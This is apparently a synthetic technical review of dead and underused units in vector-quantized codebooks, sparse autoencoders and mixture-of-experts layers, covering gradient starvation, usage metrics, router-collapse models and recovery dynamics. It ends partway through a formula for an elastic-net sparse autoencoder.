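# Unused and wasted capacity in vector-quantized codebooks, sparse autoencoders and mixture-of-experts models

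## Background: three layers that choose a few units from many

Some neural network layers store many parts of the same kind and use only a few of them for any one input. Three kinds of these layers are widely used. A vector-quantized model has a codebook, a list of vectors, and replaces each vector it computes with the closest one in the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the internal state of another network as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, so that researchers can study the directions one at a time. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer holds many subnetworks and sends each piece of text through a few of them. Here, *unit* means a code in a codebook, a latent in an SAE or an expert in an MoE layer.

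Designers add units to gain capacity, but training often leaves part of that capacity wasted. Some units are never selected, while others are selected but duplicate their neighbours or change nothing that matters in the output. *Collapse* is the usual name for all of these cases, so it helps to check each time whether the units are unused, redundant or without effect.

All three layers learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures how bad the network's output is, and each training step uses the gradient of the loss to move the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. A parameter that played no part in computing the output has a gradient of zero, so the step doesn't change it.

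### Codebooks

Van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) brought the codebook into deep learning in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, which introduced the vector-quantized variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses the input and a decoder that reconstructs it. The VQ-VAE places a codebook between them to turn an image or a sound into a grid or sequence of integers. A second model can then learn to predict those integers, much as a language model predicts words, and the decoder turns its predictions into new images or sounds. In one experiment, the encoder reduced a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels to a grid of 32 × 32 positions, each assigned one of 512 codes. Each code's index takes nine bits, so the image shrank by a factor of about 43. Codebooks have since grown. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used 65,536 codes in *NSVQ*, and they list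 image generators and vision-language models among the systems that now depend on this kind of compression.

The choice of a code is a nearest-neighbour search. For an input $x$, the encoder produces a vector $z_e(x)$, and the layer compares it with every code $e_j$:

$$k = \arg\min_j \lVert z_e(x) - e_j \rVert_2, \qquad z_q(x) = e_k$$

The decoder receives only $z_q(x)$. A small change in the encoder's output usually doesn't change which code is chosen, and at the boundary between two codes $z_q(x)$ jumps. The true derivative of the quantization step is therefore zero almost everywhere, and the encoder would learn nothing from the decoder's errors. The *straight-through estimator* avoids this by treating the quantization step as the identity in the backward pass, copying the gradient at the decoder's input to the encoder's output. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) calls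 the resulting gradient estimates biased but effective.

Since the copied gradient skips the codebook, the reconstruction error gives the codes themselves no signal. They need a loss of their own. With squared error as the reconstruction term, and $\hat{x}$ as the reconstruction, the full objective is

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[z_e(x)] - e_k \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert z_e(x) - \mathrm{sg}[e_k] \rVert^2$$

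Here sg is the stop-gradient operator, which passes a value forward unchanged and blocks the gradient on the way back. The first term trains the decoder and, through the straight-through estimator, the encoder. The second, the *embedding loss*, trains only the selected code, pulling it toward the encoder output. The third, the *commitment loss*, pulls the encoder output toward its code. Without it, the encoder's outputs could grow without limit whenever the codes learned more slowly than the encoder. Van den Oord and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25 and saw little change in results for values between 0.1 and 2.0.

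Many later models drop the embedding loss and compute the codes directly. If a code had a fixed set of encoder outputs assigned to it, its best position would be their average, as in the classical K-means clustering algorithm. Training proceeds in small batches, however, so the layer keeps running totals instead. Let $n_i$ be the number of encoder outputs in the current batch that fall to code $i$, and $z_{i,1}, z_{i,2}, \ldots$ the outputs themselves. With a decay $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the *moving-average update* is

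$$N_i \leftarrow \delta N_i + (1-\delta)\, n_i, \qquad m_i \leftarrow \delta m_i + (1-\delta) \sum_j z_{i,j}, \qquad e_i = \frac{m_i}{N_i}$$

The original paper gives this rule in an appendix with $\delta = 0.99$, though its experiments used the embedding loss. *Continuous First, Discrete Later* (Zhao, Karagodin and colleagues, 2026) describes moving averages as the typical choice today. A code with no assignments in a batch does not move under this rule either, because both totals shrink by the same factor and their ratio stays the same.

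### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE is a separate model that researchers train on the activations of a finished network, which are the vectors of numbers the network computes between its input and its output. The motivation is a hypothesis called *superposition*. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) summarizes it as the idea that networks seem to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, by storing concepts as overlapping directions. A single coordinate of an activation vector then mixes many concepts and is hard to interpret. An SAE is meant to separate them. It has more latents than the activation has dimensions, but must reconstruct each activation from only a few of those latents. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features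 from a one-layer language model, and others have since trained SAEs on vision, protein and genomic models.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard version as follows, for an activation $x$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

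The bias $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ shifts the input before encoding and shifts the reconstruction back afterwards. Row $i$ of the encoder matrix decides how strongly latent $i$ responds, and column $i$ of the decoder matrix is the direction that latent $i$ contributes. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so a latent is either off or active with some positive strength $z_i$. The loss has a reconstruction term and a penalty on the total activation:

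$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The penalty drives most latents to zero, but it also shrinks the ones that should be active, and its coefficient $\lambda$ needs tuning. A TopK SAE removes both problems by keeping the $k$ largest values, setting the rest to zero, and training on the reconstruction term alone. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained TopK SAEs with $k$ between 32 and 512. Their largest had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word). In another variant, the JumpReLU SAE, each latent has its own learned threshold.

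Researchers train an SAE for its latents more than for a low reconstruction loss. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could reconstruct everything perfectly by scattering latents densely across the space, yet have no interesting structure. An idle latent is therefore a different kind of waste from an idle code or expert.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

Each block of a large language model normally contains a feed-forward network that every token passes through. An MoE layer replaces that network with $N$ experts and a router. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues introduced the modern sparse form in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) because a model's capacity to absorb information depends on its number of parameters, but running all of them on every token takes a lot of computation. Running only a few experts per token lets the parameter count grow much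 faster than the computation.

The gap between a mixture-of-experts model's total and active parameters is now very wide. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a Pro version with 1.6 trillion parameters that activates 49 billion for each token, about 3%. *CIPHER-MoE* (2026), a paper on training efficiency, reports a configuration of 384 experts with six selected per token. The number of experts has grown partly because each expert has become smaller. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes these *fine-grained* experts by the ratio of their internal width to that of an ordinary feed-forward network.

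For a token with vector $x$, the router computes one score per expert, $s_i = r_i \cdot x$, where $r_i$ is the router's row of weights for expert $i$. The layer keeps the set $T$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores and returns

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

$E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. The formula that turns the scores into the weights $g_i$ varies. Shazeer and colleagues kept only the top $k$ scores and applied a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. DeepSeek's models have used a sigmoid and, in the latest version, the square root of a softplus function, both of which treat each score separately. Each expert is a small network. In the design that *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) describes as current, the expert multiplies the token vector by two matrices, applies a smooth activation function to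 one of the results, multiplies the two results element by element, and maps the product back to the original size with a third matrix.

The router's weights $g_i$ multiply the expert outputs, so the gradient reaches the selected scores by ordinary backpropagation, without a trick like the straight-through estimator. Shazeer and colleagues state that this requires $k > 1$. In their formula, a softmax over one surviving score equals 1 whatever the score is, so its gradient is zero. The experts and the router train with the rest of the model on next-token prediction. Builders usually add some form of *load balancing*, a loss term, bias or assignment rule that pushes the experts toward equal use.

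Real models sometimes depart from this scheme. DeepSeek's designs include a few shared experts that process every token. In the first several blocks of *DeepSeek-V4*, a fixed hash function of the token's identity picks the experts, so the choice is not learned.

### What the layers have in common, and what they do not

The formulas follow the same four steps. The papers above each describe their own layer, and the common scheme is an inference from their equations.

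| Step | Codebook | SAE | MoE layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Distance from the encoder output to every code | Dot product of the shifted activation with every encoder row, plus a bias | Dot product of the token vector with every router row |
| Select | The nearest code | All positive scores (ReLU) or the $k$ largest (TopK) | The $k$ highest scores |
| Compute | Output the code itself | Add the selected decoder columns, each scaled by its activation | Run the selected experts and add their weighted outputs |
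| Update | The selected code | Encoder row and decoder column of each active latent | The selected experts and their router rows |

Picking the nearest code, as in the codebook column, is in effect linear scoring with a dot product and a bias. Expanding the squared distance gives $\lVert z - e_j \rVert^2 = \lVert z \rVert^2 - 2\, z \cdot e_j + \lVert e_j \rVert^2$. The first term is the same for every code, so the nearest code is the one with the largest value of $z \cdot e_j - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert e_j \rVert^2$. The bias penalizes long code vectors, and the codebook keeps only the top result. A mixture-of-experts router can also be very nearly a codebook with moving-average updates. Ahrac and colleagues replaced a learned router with a running average, for each expert, of the token vectors sent to it, and assigned tokens by their cosine similarity to those averages. The language model trained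 this way predicted text only modestly worse than with a learned router.

The last row of the table describes the plain version of each layer, without load-balancing terms or other additions that affect unselected units. Parameters that all units share, such as the bias $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ in an SAE, are trained on every input.

The three layers also differ in how many units they pick and how large those units are. A codebook picks exactly one code per position, so codes compete to represent each vector. An SAE or an MoE layer picks several units and adds their contributions, so a unit can stay in use by supplying only part of the output. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ comes close to a codebook, except that it can still scale the direction it picks. A code is one vector, a latent is a pair of vectors and a bias, and an expert is a whole subnetwork, with millions of parameters in a large model. An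 idle expert therefore wastes much more memory than an idle code, and where experts sit on separate machines, the processor that hosts it may also be idle.

A codebook layer uses the same vector to score a code and to produce its output. An SAE scores each latent with an encoder row and produces its output with a decoder column, while an MoE layer scores each expert with a router row and the expert computes the output. A latent or an expert, unlike a code, can therefore have a useful output and still go unselected because its scoring vector points the wrong way.

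The three layers also differ in whether their inputs change during training. An SAE trains on the activations of a frozen network, so the same text always yields the same input vector. A codebook's input comes from an encoder that is still learning, so the vector for a given image may change as training proceeds. The same is true of an MoE layer, whose token vectors come from earlier blocks of a model still in training.

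### Measures of use

*Utilization* is the share of units that a given dataset selects at least once. Lu and colleagues compute it on the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. With about 65,000 codes, they report values from 1.4% (roughly 900 codes) to 100%, depending on the training method.

The *dead rate* is the share of units that stay unselected, or inactive, over a stated window of data. With the same data and threshold, it equals one minus the utilization, but researchers use very different windows. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens, and 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE (more than a million) were dead by this definition. Simon and colleagues define a dead latent as one that never activates on any input, and use a sample of 100,000 for their calculations. The window can determine whether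 a latent counts as dead. A latent that fires on average once in a million tokens will almost certainly fire within 10 million tokens, but has only about a 10% chance of firing within 100,000. Rules for codebooks can use much shorter windows. Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026), in *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, used a window of 10 batches and treated a code as inactive if its assignments stayed below a threshold; a threshold of 2 worked best. Their rule triggers resets during training, so it can rely on less data than a final count needs.

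Utilization and dead rate treat a unit selected once like a unit selected a million times. *Perplexity of use* takes the frequencies into account. Let $p_i$ be the share of all selections that go to unit $i$. Then

$$\text{perplexity of use} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy of the selections. Reyhanian and Wiskott interpret the perplexity as the effective number of active codes. It is 1 if the same code is always selected and equals the size of the codebook if all codes are selected equally often. They apply it only to codebooks, but the formula also works for latents and experts, provided each $p_i$ is a share of all selections, so that the shares sum to one. Language-model papers also use "perplexity" for a measure of how well a model predicts text. That is a related but different quantity, and lower values of it are better.

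Work on MoE layers pays more attention to the busiest unit, because in a model spread over many machines the most heavily loaded expert holds up the rest. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, define the maximal violation, or *MaxVio*, as

$$\text{MaxVio} = \frac{\max_i \text{Load}_i}{\overline{\text{Load}}} - 1$$

Here $\overline{\text{Load}}$ is an expert's fair share, the token count it would have if the load were perfectly even, and $\text{Load}_i$ is the count that expert $i$ actually receives. They compute it either over a whole validation set, which shows the long-run balance, or over single training batches, which bears more on speed, and then average over the layers of the model. For two models with a billion parameters and different balancing methods they report validation-set values of 0.72 and 0.04. In the first,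 the busiest expert in a typical layer carried 72% more than its fair share.

The maximum possible MaxVio depends on the layer. If every token selects $k$ of $N$ experts, an expert can receive at most all the tokens, so MaxVio cannot exceed $N/k - 1$. This limit is 63 for six experts out of 384, and 1,023 for a codebook of 1,024 codes. MaxVio also barely reflects idle units. In a layer of 64 experts where two receive nothing and the other 62 share the load equally, MaxVio is about 0.03, lower than the better of the two values above.

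*Effective dimension* has nothing to do with frequency. It describes how many independent directions a set of vectors occupies. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the vectors vary most, with variances $v_1 \ge v_2 \ge \ldots$, and Zhao and colleagues take the smallest number of directions that together explain 99% of the variance:

$$d_{\mathrm{eff}} = \min\Big\{ m : \frac{v_1 + \dots + v_m}{\sum_i v_i} \ge 0.99 \Big\}$$

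They apply it to the encoder's outputs and to the codes. The other two kinds of measure can give good results when this one gives a poor result. In an audio model with 512-dimensional vectors, for example, Zhao and colleagues found full utilization but an effective dimension of 4.

### A worked example

If 10 codes in a codebook of 1,024 share 90% of selections equally, and the remaining 1,014 share the other 10% equally, each popular code has a frequency of 0.09 and each rare code has a frequency of 0.1/1,014, or one in 10,140.

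Every code has some chance of selection, so on a large enough dataset utilization is 100% and the dead rate is zero. The popular codes contribute 0.9 × ln(1/0.09) ≈ 2.17 to the entropy and the rare ones contribute 0.1 × ln(10,140) ≈ 0.92. The total is about 3.09, so the perplexity is exp(3.09), or about 22. A popular code's share of 0.09 is about 92 times the mean share of 1/1,024, so MaxVio is about 91.

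Two other codebooks of the same size make useful comparisons.

| Codebook of 1,024 codes | Utilization | Perplexity of use | MaxVio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All codes equally frequent | 100% | 1,024 | 0 |
| 10 codes take 90%, 1,014 share the rest | 100% | about 22 | about 91 |
| 22 codes equally frequent, 1,002 never selected | 2.1% | 22 | about 46 |

The first and second codebooks have the same utilization, and the second and third have nearly the same perplexity. MaxVio differs across all three, but by that measure the third is better balanced than the second, even though 98% of the third's codes are idle. None of these numbers determines the effective dimension, because the 1,024 vectors could spread through the whole space or lie along a single line without changing any value in the table.

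Measured utilization also depends on the size of the dataset. With 10,140 selections, each rare code in the second codebook would come up once on average, and about 37% of the rare codes would not come up at all. Measured utilization would be about 64%, while perplexity would fall only from 22 to about 21. With 100,000 selections, almost every rare code would appear, and measured utilization would return to about 100% for the same codebook.

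## The view that unselected units starve

The oldest explanation of collapse is a feedback loop. When a layer selects a unit, that unit gets a gradient and improves, so the layer selects it more often. The other units get no training and fall further behind, which is called *starvation*. If this explanation is right, a small early lead, even from random initialization, can determine which units a trained model uses.

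### From dead units to self-reinforcing routers

Competitive learning is a family of methods from the 1970s and 1980s for sorting inputs into groups without labels. Each unit holds a weight vector. For an input $x$, the unit with the closest weights wins and moves toward the input, and the others stay where they are:

$$w_{\text{win}} \leftarrow w_{\text{win}} + \eta\,(x - w_{\text{win}})$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. An early model of this family comes from Grossberg's (1976) paper on the development of neural feature detectors, *Adaptive pattern classification and universal recoding*. Rumelhart and Zipser (1985) studied competitive learning as a way for a network to discover features. Grossberg (1987), in *Competitive Learning*, objected that the 1976 paper had already shown that learning in such models is unstable over time. If the inputs don't form clear groups, each new input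 can move the winning unit, so that the categories never settle.

Units that never move are a separate problem, caused by the rule that only winners learn. The Neural Network Toolbox manual page *Bias Learning Rule (learncon)* (2005) gives a standard account of these "dead neurons". Their weights start far from every input, so they never win, however long training continues. The manual's remedy is a bias in favour of units that rarely win, an idea related to DeSieno's conscience mechanism and to modern load balancing.

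In this account, a dead neuron is out of reach, but nothing makes the winners stronger over time. Shazeer and colleagues added a feedback loop that does so in 2017. They saw their router settle into giving large weights to the same few experts, and called the imbalance "self-reinforcing" because the favoured experts train faster, so the router selects them even more. They credited Eigen and colleagues (2013) with describing the same effect. They proposed the loop to explain what they saw, but did not test it separately. It has since become standard background knowledge. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 2,000 training runs, states as background that routers without a balancing mechanism usually send tokens, and therefore gradient, to a small subset of experts.

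The same feedback loop can also help experts specialize. Shazeer and colleagues noticed that the router's weights became more varied as the experts specialized, and they called this a virtuous cycle. An expert that gets slightly better at one kind of text should receive more of it, but the feedback does harm when one expert is chosen for every kind.

### Why an unselected unit gets no gradient

Let $\theta_j$ stand for all the parameters of unit $j$, and $y$ for the layer's output. By the chain rule,

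$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial \theta_j}$$

If the layer does not select unit $j$, $\theta_j$ does not appear in the formula for $y$, and the second factor is zero. Changing $\theta_j$ could still alter the output by changing which units the layer selects, but a small enough change leaves the selection as it was, so the derivative is zero except at an exact tie, where it doesn't exist. The gradient therefore carries no information about whether the loss would fall if the layer selected unit $j$ instead.

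**Codebooks.** A code learns only from the embedding loss. When the layer selects code $k$, the gradient of that loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_j} = \begin{cases} 2\,\big(e_k - z_e(x)\big) & j = k \\ 0 & j \neq k \end{cases}$$

A gradient step moves $e_k$ toward the encoder output by $2\eta\,(z_e(x) - e_k)$. This is the competitive-learning rule with twice the learning rate, so a VQ-VAE has the same dead-unit problem.

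**Sparse autoencoders.** Write $w_i$ for the encoder row of latent $i$, $b_i$ for its bias, $d_i$ for its decoder column, and $u_i = w_i \cdot (x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_i$ for its score before the ReLU. The coefficient of the L1 penalty is $\lambda_1$ from here on, because $\lambda$ has another meaning below. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_i} = -2 z_i\,(x - \hat{x}), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = \begin{cases} \lambda_1 - 2\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) & u_i > 0 \\ 0 & u_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

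The encoder row and bias affect the loss only through $u_i$. When $u_i$ is negative, $z_i$ is zero and none of the latent's parameters get a gradient. A TopK SAE has no penalty, but the condition for getting a gradient is stricter, since even a latent with a positive score gets none unless its score is among the $k$ largest.

**Mixture-of-experts layers.** The layer never runs an unselected expert, so the expert's own weights get a zero gradient. Its router row is less simple. When the softmax covers only the top $k$ scores, as in Shazeer and colleagues' router, the weights of the other experts are exactly zero, and so are the gradients of their scores. Some other routers apply the softmax to all $N$ scores first and then keep the top $k$ weights without rescaling them. In that version the score of an unselected expert does get a gradient, because it appears in the softmax's denominator:

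$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = -\,g_j \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial y} \cdot y\right)$$

This expression does not include the output $E_j(x)$, so the gradient would be the same whether expert $j$ were excellent or useless. The gradient depends on whether a smaller or larger total output would have lowered the loss. It is also proportional to $g_j$, so it is weakest for the experts with the lowest scores. Li and colleagues note that with one active expert, each token updates only one router row. They suggest that the lack of comparison between rows may explain why their models with one active expert did worse than the trend.

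A zero gradient on a single input is normal. In a layer that picks six of 384 experts, each expert is not selected for 98.4% of tokens even when all experts are used equally. A unit starts to starve when it is not selected on nearly every input. Even then, it can be selected again without moving if the inputs or the competing units move. Inputs do move in codebooks and MoE layers, where encoder drift can hurt units as well as help them.

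Common optimizers also complicate this view slightly, because they can change a unit that receives no gradient. Adam steps along a running average of past gradients, so a unit keeps moving for a while after its gradient becomes zero. Weight decay shrinks parameters at every step, whether or not they had a gradient.

The derivation explains why unused units stay as they are, but not why used units become more likely to be selected. For MoE layers, Shazeer and colleagues described how a selected expert improves and the router learns to select it more often. In a codebook, the commitment loss pulls the encoder's outputs toward the codes already in use, which can leave the other codes further away. In an SAE, the active latents reduce the residual $x - \hat{x}$, and by the formula above, a smaller residual leaves less for any other latent to gain. The codebook and SAE explanations are inferences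 from the loss functions, and the evidence for a rich-get-richer effect comes mainly from routers.

### A two-expert model of the loop

The simplest mathematical version of the loop is due to Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*. The model has two experts with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, and no inputs. At each step the router picks an expert at random, with softmax probabilities

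$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/T}}{e^{r_1/T} + e^{r_2/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the scores matter: at a high temperature the choice is close to a coin toss. After each choice, the selected expert's score rises by a small amount proportional to $a$, the strength of reinforcement. Both scores also decay toward zero at a forgetting rate $\lambda$, and each drifts at a constant rate $b_i$ that stands for any built-in advantage. When the steps are small, the random process follows its average:

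$$\frac{dr_i}{dt} = a\,p_i - \lambda r_i + b_i$$

Only the difference between the scores affects the choice. With $y = r_1 - r_2$ and $h = b_1 - b_2$, and since $p_1 - p_2 = \tanh(y/2T)$ for a two-way softmax, subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = a \tanh\!\Big(\frac{y}{2T}\Big) - \lambda y + h$$

The first term widens the gap and the second closes it. Suppose neither expert has a built-in advantage, so $h = 0$. For a small gap, $\tanh(y/2T)$ is about $y/2T$, and the gap grows at the rate $a/2T - \lambda$. Balance is therefore stable as long as $a$ is at most $2\lambda T$. Above that value, the balanced state becomes unstable and two new stable states appear, one favouring each expert.

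With $T = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the threshold is $a = 0.2$. At $a = 0.15$, any initial gap shrinks and the load returns to 50/50. At $a = 0.4$, a small gap grows, at first doubling about every seven units of time, until the two terms cancel at $0.4\tanh(y/2) = 0.1y$. The solution is $y \approx 3.83$, where one expert, chosen by chance, gets about 98% of the load.

The model also has *hysteresis*, meaning that its state depends on its history as well as on its current settings. Suppose that expert 1 holds the 98%, and that expert 2 slowly gains a built-in advantage, so that $h$ becomes negative. Kiselev derives the value at which the first expert's hold breaks:

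$$H(a) = 2\lambda T\,(\sinh q \cosh q - q), \qquad \cosh q = \sqrt{\frac{a}{2\lambda T}}$$

In the example, $H$ is about 0.107. As $h$ falls toward −0.107, the load moves only from 98/2 to 85/15. Just past that point it jumps, and expert 2 ends up with more than 99%. The load changes little when expert 2's advantage is removed, and expert 2 keeps its lead until $h$ reaches +0.107. The load never settles at 50/50 during the cycle. Restoring balance requires bringing $a$ below 0.2 or raising $\lambda$ or $T$. Negative feedback on load can do this because it subtracts directly from $a$ in this model.

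Kiselev simulated the random version in batches and found that its average behaviour followed the equation and that the hysteresis loop widened with $a$ as predicted. Trained models gave rougher support. In one, two linear experts fit a function with two different halves, and a smooth router mixed their outputs. With little or no imposed bias, the router kept both experts in use and placed the boundary near the middle. It collapsed when Kiselev added a large constant bias toward one expert. With hard selection of a single expert, the load became one-sided much more easily, and a balancing penalty delayed the change. These experiments show that a trained router can be pushed into collapse, but not that it collapses by itself. A test on handwritten digits needed deliberately narrow experts, because one wide expert could do the whole task and collapse then hardly affected accuracy.

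The model's central assumption is that the reinforcement $a$ is constant, so selection raises an expert's score however well the expert did. In real training, a poor result can lower the score. The model's experts also can't divide the inputs between them, unlike those in the smooth trained model.

Another difficulty is that a larger layer should be safer at a fixed $a$, but in practice larger banks of units tend to lose a larger share of them. With $N$ equal scores, each expert's probability is $1/N$ and responds to its own score only about $1/N$ as strongly. Kiselev finds that balance becomes unstable when $a$ exceeds $N\lambda T$, which in the example rises from 0.2 for two experts to 6.4 for 64.

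Part of the mismatch arises because a linearized threshold shows only whether small deviations from balance grow. In the same equations with 64 experts and $a = 1$, the balanced state is stable, but so is a state in which one expert takes about 99.7% of the load. Such lopsided states exist once $a$ passes about 0.7. (This calculation extends Kiselev's equations and is not in the paper.) A strong early disturbance could therefore collapse a layer that the linear threshold classes as safe. But 0.7 is well above 0.2, so the model doesn't explain why larger banks would do worse.

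Hard selection may starve units by limiting how many examples train each one. Shazeer and colleagues point out that when a router picks $k$ of $N$ experts for each of $b$ examples, an expert receives about $kb/N$ examples per batch. Adding experts without enlarging the batch therefore leaves each one with fewer training examples. In a codebook, a batch with $b$ encoder outputs can train at most $b$ codes.

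### How long recovery takes

Kiselev's model describes where a router settles. In *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026) study how long a suppressed expert takes to recover once it has become the better choice. They treat training as continuous gradient descent on the router's scores and the output as a mix of all experts, weighted by their probabilities.

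Take two experts, with probability $p$ on the suppressed one. Let $\Delta g$ be its advantage, the rate at which the loss would fall if weight moved to it from the other expert. The gradient of the loss with respect to either score has size $p(1-p)\,\Delta g$, because a softmax near its limits barely responds to its scores. Descent moves the two scores apart at twice that rate. Converting the change in scores back into a change in probability brings in the factor $p(1-p)$ again:

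$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p^2(1-p)^2\,\Delta g$$

The first factor makes the score move slowly, and the second makes the probability respond weakly to that movement. For a small starting probability $\varepsilon$ and a constant advantage $\Delta g$, the time to reach a fixed threshold is about $1/(2\varepsilon\,\Delta g)$. An expert whose starting probability is 100 times lower therefore takes about 100 times as long, even with the same advantage.

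Xu and colleagues compare this with two other ways of moving the probabilities under the same advantage. In one, a single factor $p(1-p)$ remains, and in the other, the probabilities move directly without passing through the softmax. Their formulas give these times for reaching a probability of 0.25 when $\Delta g = 1$:

| Starting probability | Gradient descent on scores | Single factor | Direct movement |
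|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 52 | 3.5 | 0.48 |
| 0.0001 | 5,006 | 8.1 | 0.50 |

The long delay therefore comes from how plain gradient descent acts through a softmax. Adam may remove part of the delay because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, but this is an inference, as the formulas do not cover Adam.

With more than two experts, recovery can be faster. If the most heavily weighted of the other experts are also the worst, gradient descent lowers their scores, and the suppressed expert gains weight relative to them. Xu and colleagues show that when the strength of this effect stays steady, recovery time grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

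They also let the experts learn. In a simplified model where all experts share one target and each can output any vector, no expert's probability falls to zero in the long run. The proof relies on the error vanishing. As the active experts fit the target, the gradient disappears and the router's scores stop changing. A suppressed expert therefore keeps a positive probability, but it may be very small, and no gradient remains to raise it because the other experts already fit the target.

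To test recovery in a real network, Xu and colleagues trained a six-layer language model on news text, with eight experts per layer, two active per token, and no load balancing. After about 30,000 steps, they suppressed one expert in each of four middle layers for 1,024 steps. They then set its average probability to a value between 0.5% and 4% and continued training in two branches on the same data. One branch trained normally. In the other, for one class of news text, they averaged the gradients of the router rows for the suppressed expert and a heavily used expert, and applied that average to both rows. This removed the difference in gradient that could favour either expert on that class.

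An expert counted as recovered once its average probability was at least 5% at two successive checks, 64 steps apart. The intervention raised the mean recovery time from 796 to 841 steps (95% confidence interval for the difference, 31 to 58), with runs that didn't recover counted as 1,024 steps. The share of runs that recovered within 1,024 steps fell from 45% to 36%. When each expert could process only a limited number of tokens, the intervention delayed recovery by 59 steps. The gradient contrast between experts therefore helps a suppressed expert recover, though much of the recovery happened without it.

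In the untouched branch, 86% of the experts that started at 4% recovered within the window, compared with 11% of those that started at 0.5%. Experts that started lower recovered more slowly, but four starting values and a cut-off at 1,024 steps aren't enough to confirm the one-over-$\varepsilon$ law. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues stopped suppressing the expert, and it recovered in 24 of 32 cases without any balancing. Starvation was often reversible here. However, unlike an expert that has never trained, these experts had already had about 30,000 steps of training, so they could contribute as soon as tokens reached them.

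Neither theory fully describes hard top-$k$ routing. In a dense softmax, every expert contributes to every output, so a suppressed expert's gradient is small but never zero, and it can recover slowly. In a top-$k$ layer that rescales the selected weights, the gradient is exactly zero below the cut-off, so an expert's average probability is a poor guide to whether it is learning. Suppose an expert in a top-2 layer of eight has an average probability of 1%. If it gets 1% on every token while the others share the rest about equally, it is never selected and learns nothing. If it gets nearly 100% on one token in a hundred, it trains at full strength on those tokens and may be a healthy specialist. Kiselev observed the first case with hard selection and describes such "dead-router" states as practically irreversible, unlike the smooth model's collapse, which a large enough change in $h$ can undo.

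### Starved latents in sparse autoencoders

A ReLU latent can enter the zero-gradient region especially easily. On every input where the latent is active, the L1 penalty adds $\lambda_1$ to the gradient of its score, which pushes the score down. The reconstruction term outweighs this push only if the latent's direction matches the remaining error well enough that $2\,d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$ exceeds $\lambda_1$. The score of a latent that is not yet useful therefore falls. Once the score is negative on every input, neither term acts on the latent, so the reconstruction term can't bring it back.

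A high learning rate can have the same effect in one step. If a latent's highest score on any input is 0.3 and an update lowers its bias by 0.4, the latent will no longer activate on any input unless its encoder row or the shared bias changes enough to compensate. This follows from the gradient formula, but the formula doesn't show how many latents die this way in practice. Counting them would require separating latents that died during training from those that were dead before it began.

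Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that the L1 penalty is the cause and the ReLU's zero gradient is only the last stage. For a fixed dictionary, each input has an ideal sparse code, which minimizes the reconstruction error plus the penalty. Finding this code normally takes an iterative search, but an SAE has to approximate it in one step, with a matrix multiplication and a ReLU. This is feasible if the ideal code changes smoothly with the input. When dictionary directions are similar to each other, a small change in the input can shift the code sharply from one latent to another, and a shallow encoder can't reproduce that shift.

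The argument depends on how close to parallel the active directions are. For two unit-length directions with cosine similarity $c$, the matrix of their dot products has eigenvalues $1 + c$ and $1 - c$. The sensitivity of the ideal code grows with the inverse of the smaller eigenvalue. That inverse is 1 for perpendicular directions and 100 for $c = 0.99$.

Their remedy, the *adaptive elastic net* SAE, changes the penalty:

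$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i \omega_i\, |z_i| + \lambda_2 \lVert z \rVert^2$$

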